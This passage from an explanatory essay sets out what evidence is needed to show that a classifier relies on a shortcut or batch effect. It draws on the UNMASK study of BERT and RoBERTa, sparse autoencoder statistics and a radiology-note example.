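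This would make most genomic explanations more trustworthy, but it would not necessarily expose a batch effect. Three methods can all correctly show that a model relies on fragment length, and masking would confirm it, but these results would not show whether the length reflects disease or a laboratory delay.

### What a convincing claim needs

Work on ordinary text offers a useful example of how to prove that a model uses a shortcut. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied BERT and RoBERTa, two language models trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. The word "never" is associated with contradiction in the training data (odds ratio 2.86), but that alone doesn't show that either model uses it.

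UNMASK first uses a language model to propose surface patterns, each written as a line of code that can be run on any sentence. It keeps a pattern only if its association with a label is significant in two separate parts of the data. It then has the pattern edited out of sentences without changing their meaning, and measures how much the prediction changes. BERT and RoBERTa had learned from the same sentences but differed in which patterns they used. Of ten patterns, nine affected BERT and six affected RoBERTa. On a separate task, judging whether a review is positive, none did.

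When a sentence contains several suspect patterns, UNMASK normally removes them together, so a harmless pattern can seem harmful if a harmful one often appears with it. Removing one pattern at a time would avoid this.

A claim that a biomedical model relies on ancestry or batch needs a control, preferably a second model trained on data where the suspected cue is equally common in cases and controls. If the tool also flags the shortcut in that second model, that is a false alarm. False alarms matter most when shortcuts are uncommon. For example, if 20 of 100 classifiers have a certain shortcut, and a tool flags 80% of those but also 40% of the rest, it will correctly flag 16 and wrongly flag 32, so two-thirds of its warnings will be false.

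The result should also recur when researchers retrain the SAE, and ideally the classifier, from different starting points. They also need to account for how many features they tested. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that among thousands of features, many will correlate with any target by chance. At a significance threshold of 0.05, about 410 of 8,192 features would do so.

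An intervention must then show that the prediction depends on the cue, and how much. For example, *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) identified "chest examination" as a phrase that a classifier of radiology notes associated with the absence of disease. Adding the phrase to every note did not change any patient's actual condition, but the classifier detected 2.2% fewer of the notes that described a finding. The classifier therefore relied on the phrase, but most of its performance did not depend on it.

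Finally, researchers need patients for whom the association between the cue and the disease is different, ideally a group in which it is reversed. Patients who are harder to diagnose can push the AUROC towards 0.5, but usually not far below it. In the first section's example, the rule "population A means disease" scored 0.50 on balanced data and 0.20 where the proportions were reversed. A score of 0.50 could mean that the classifier had stopped working, but 0.20 means that it was still following a rule that was wrong for these patients.
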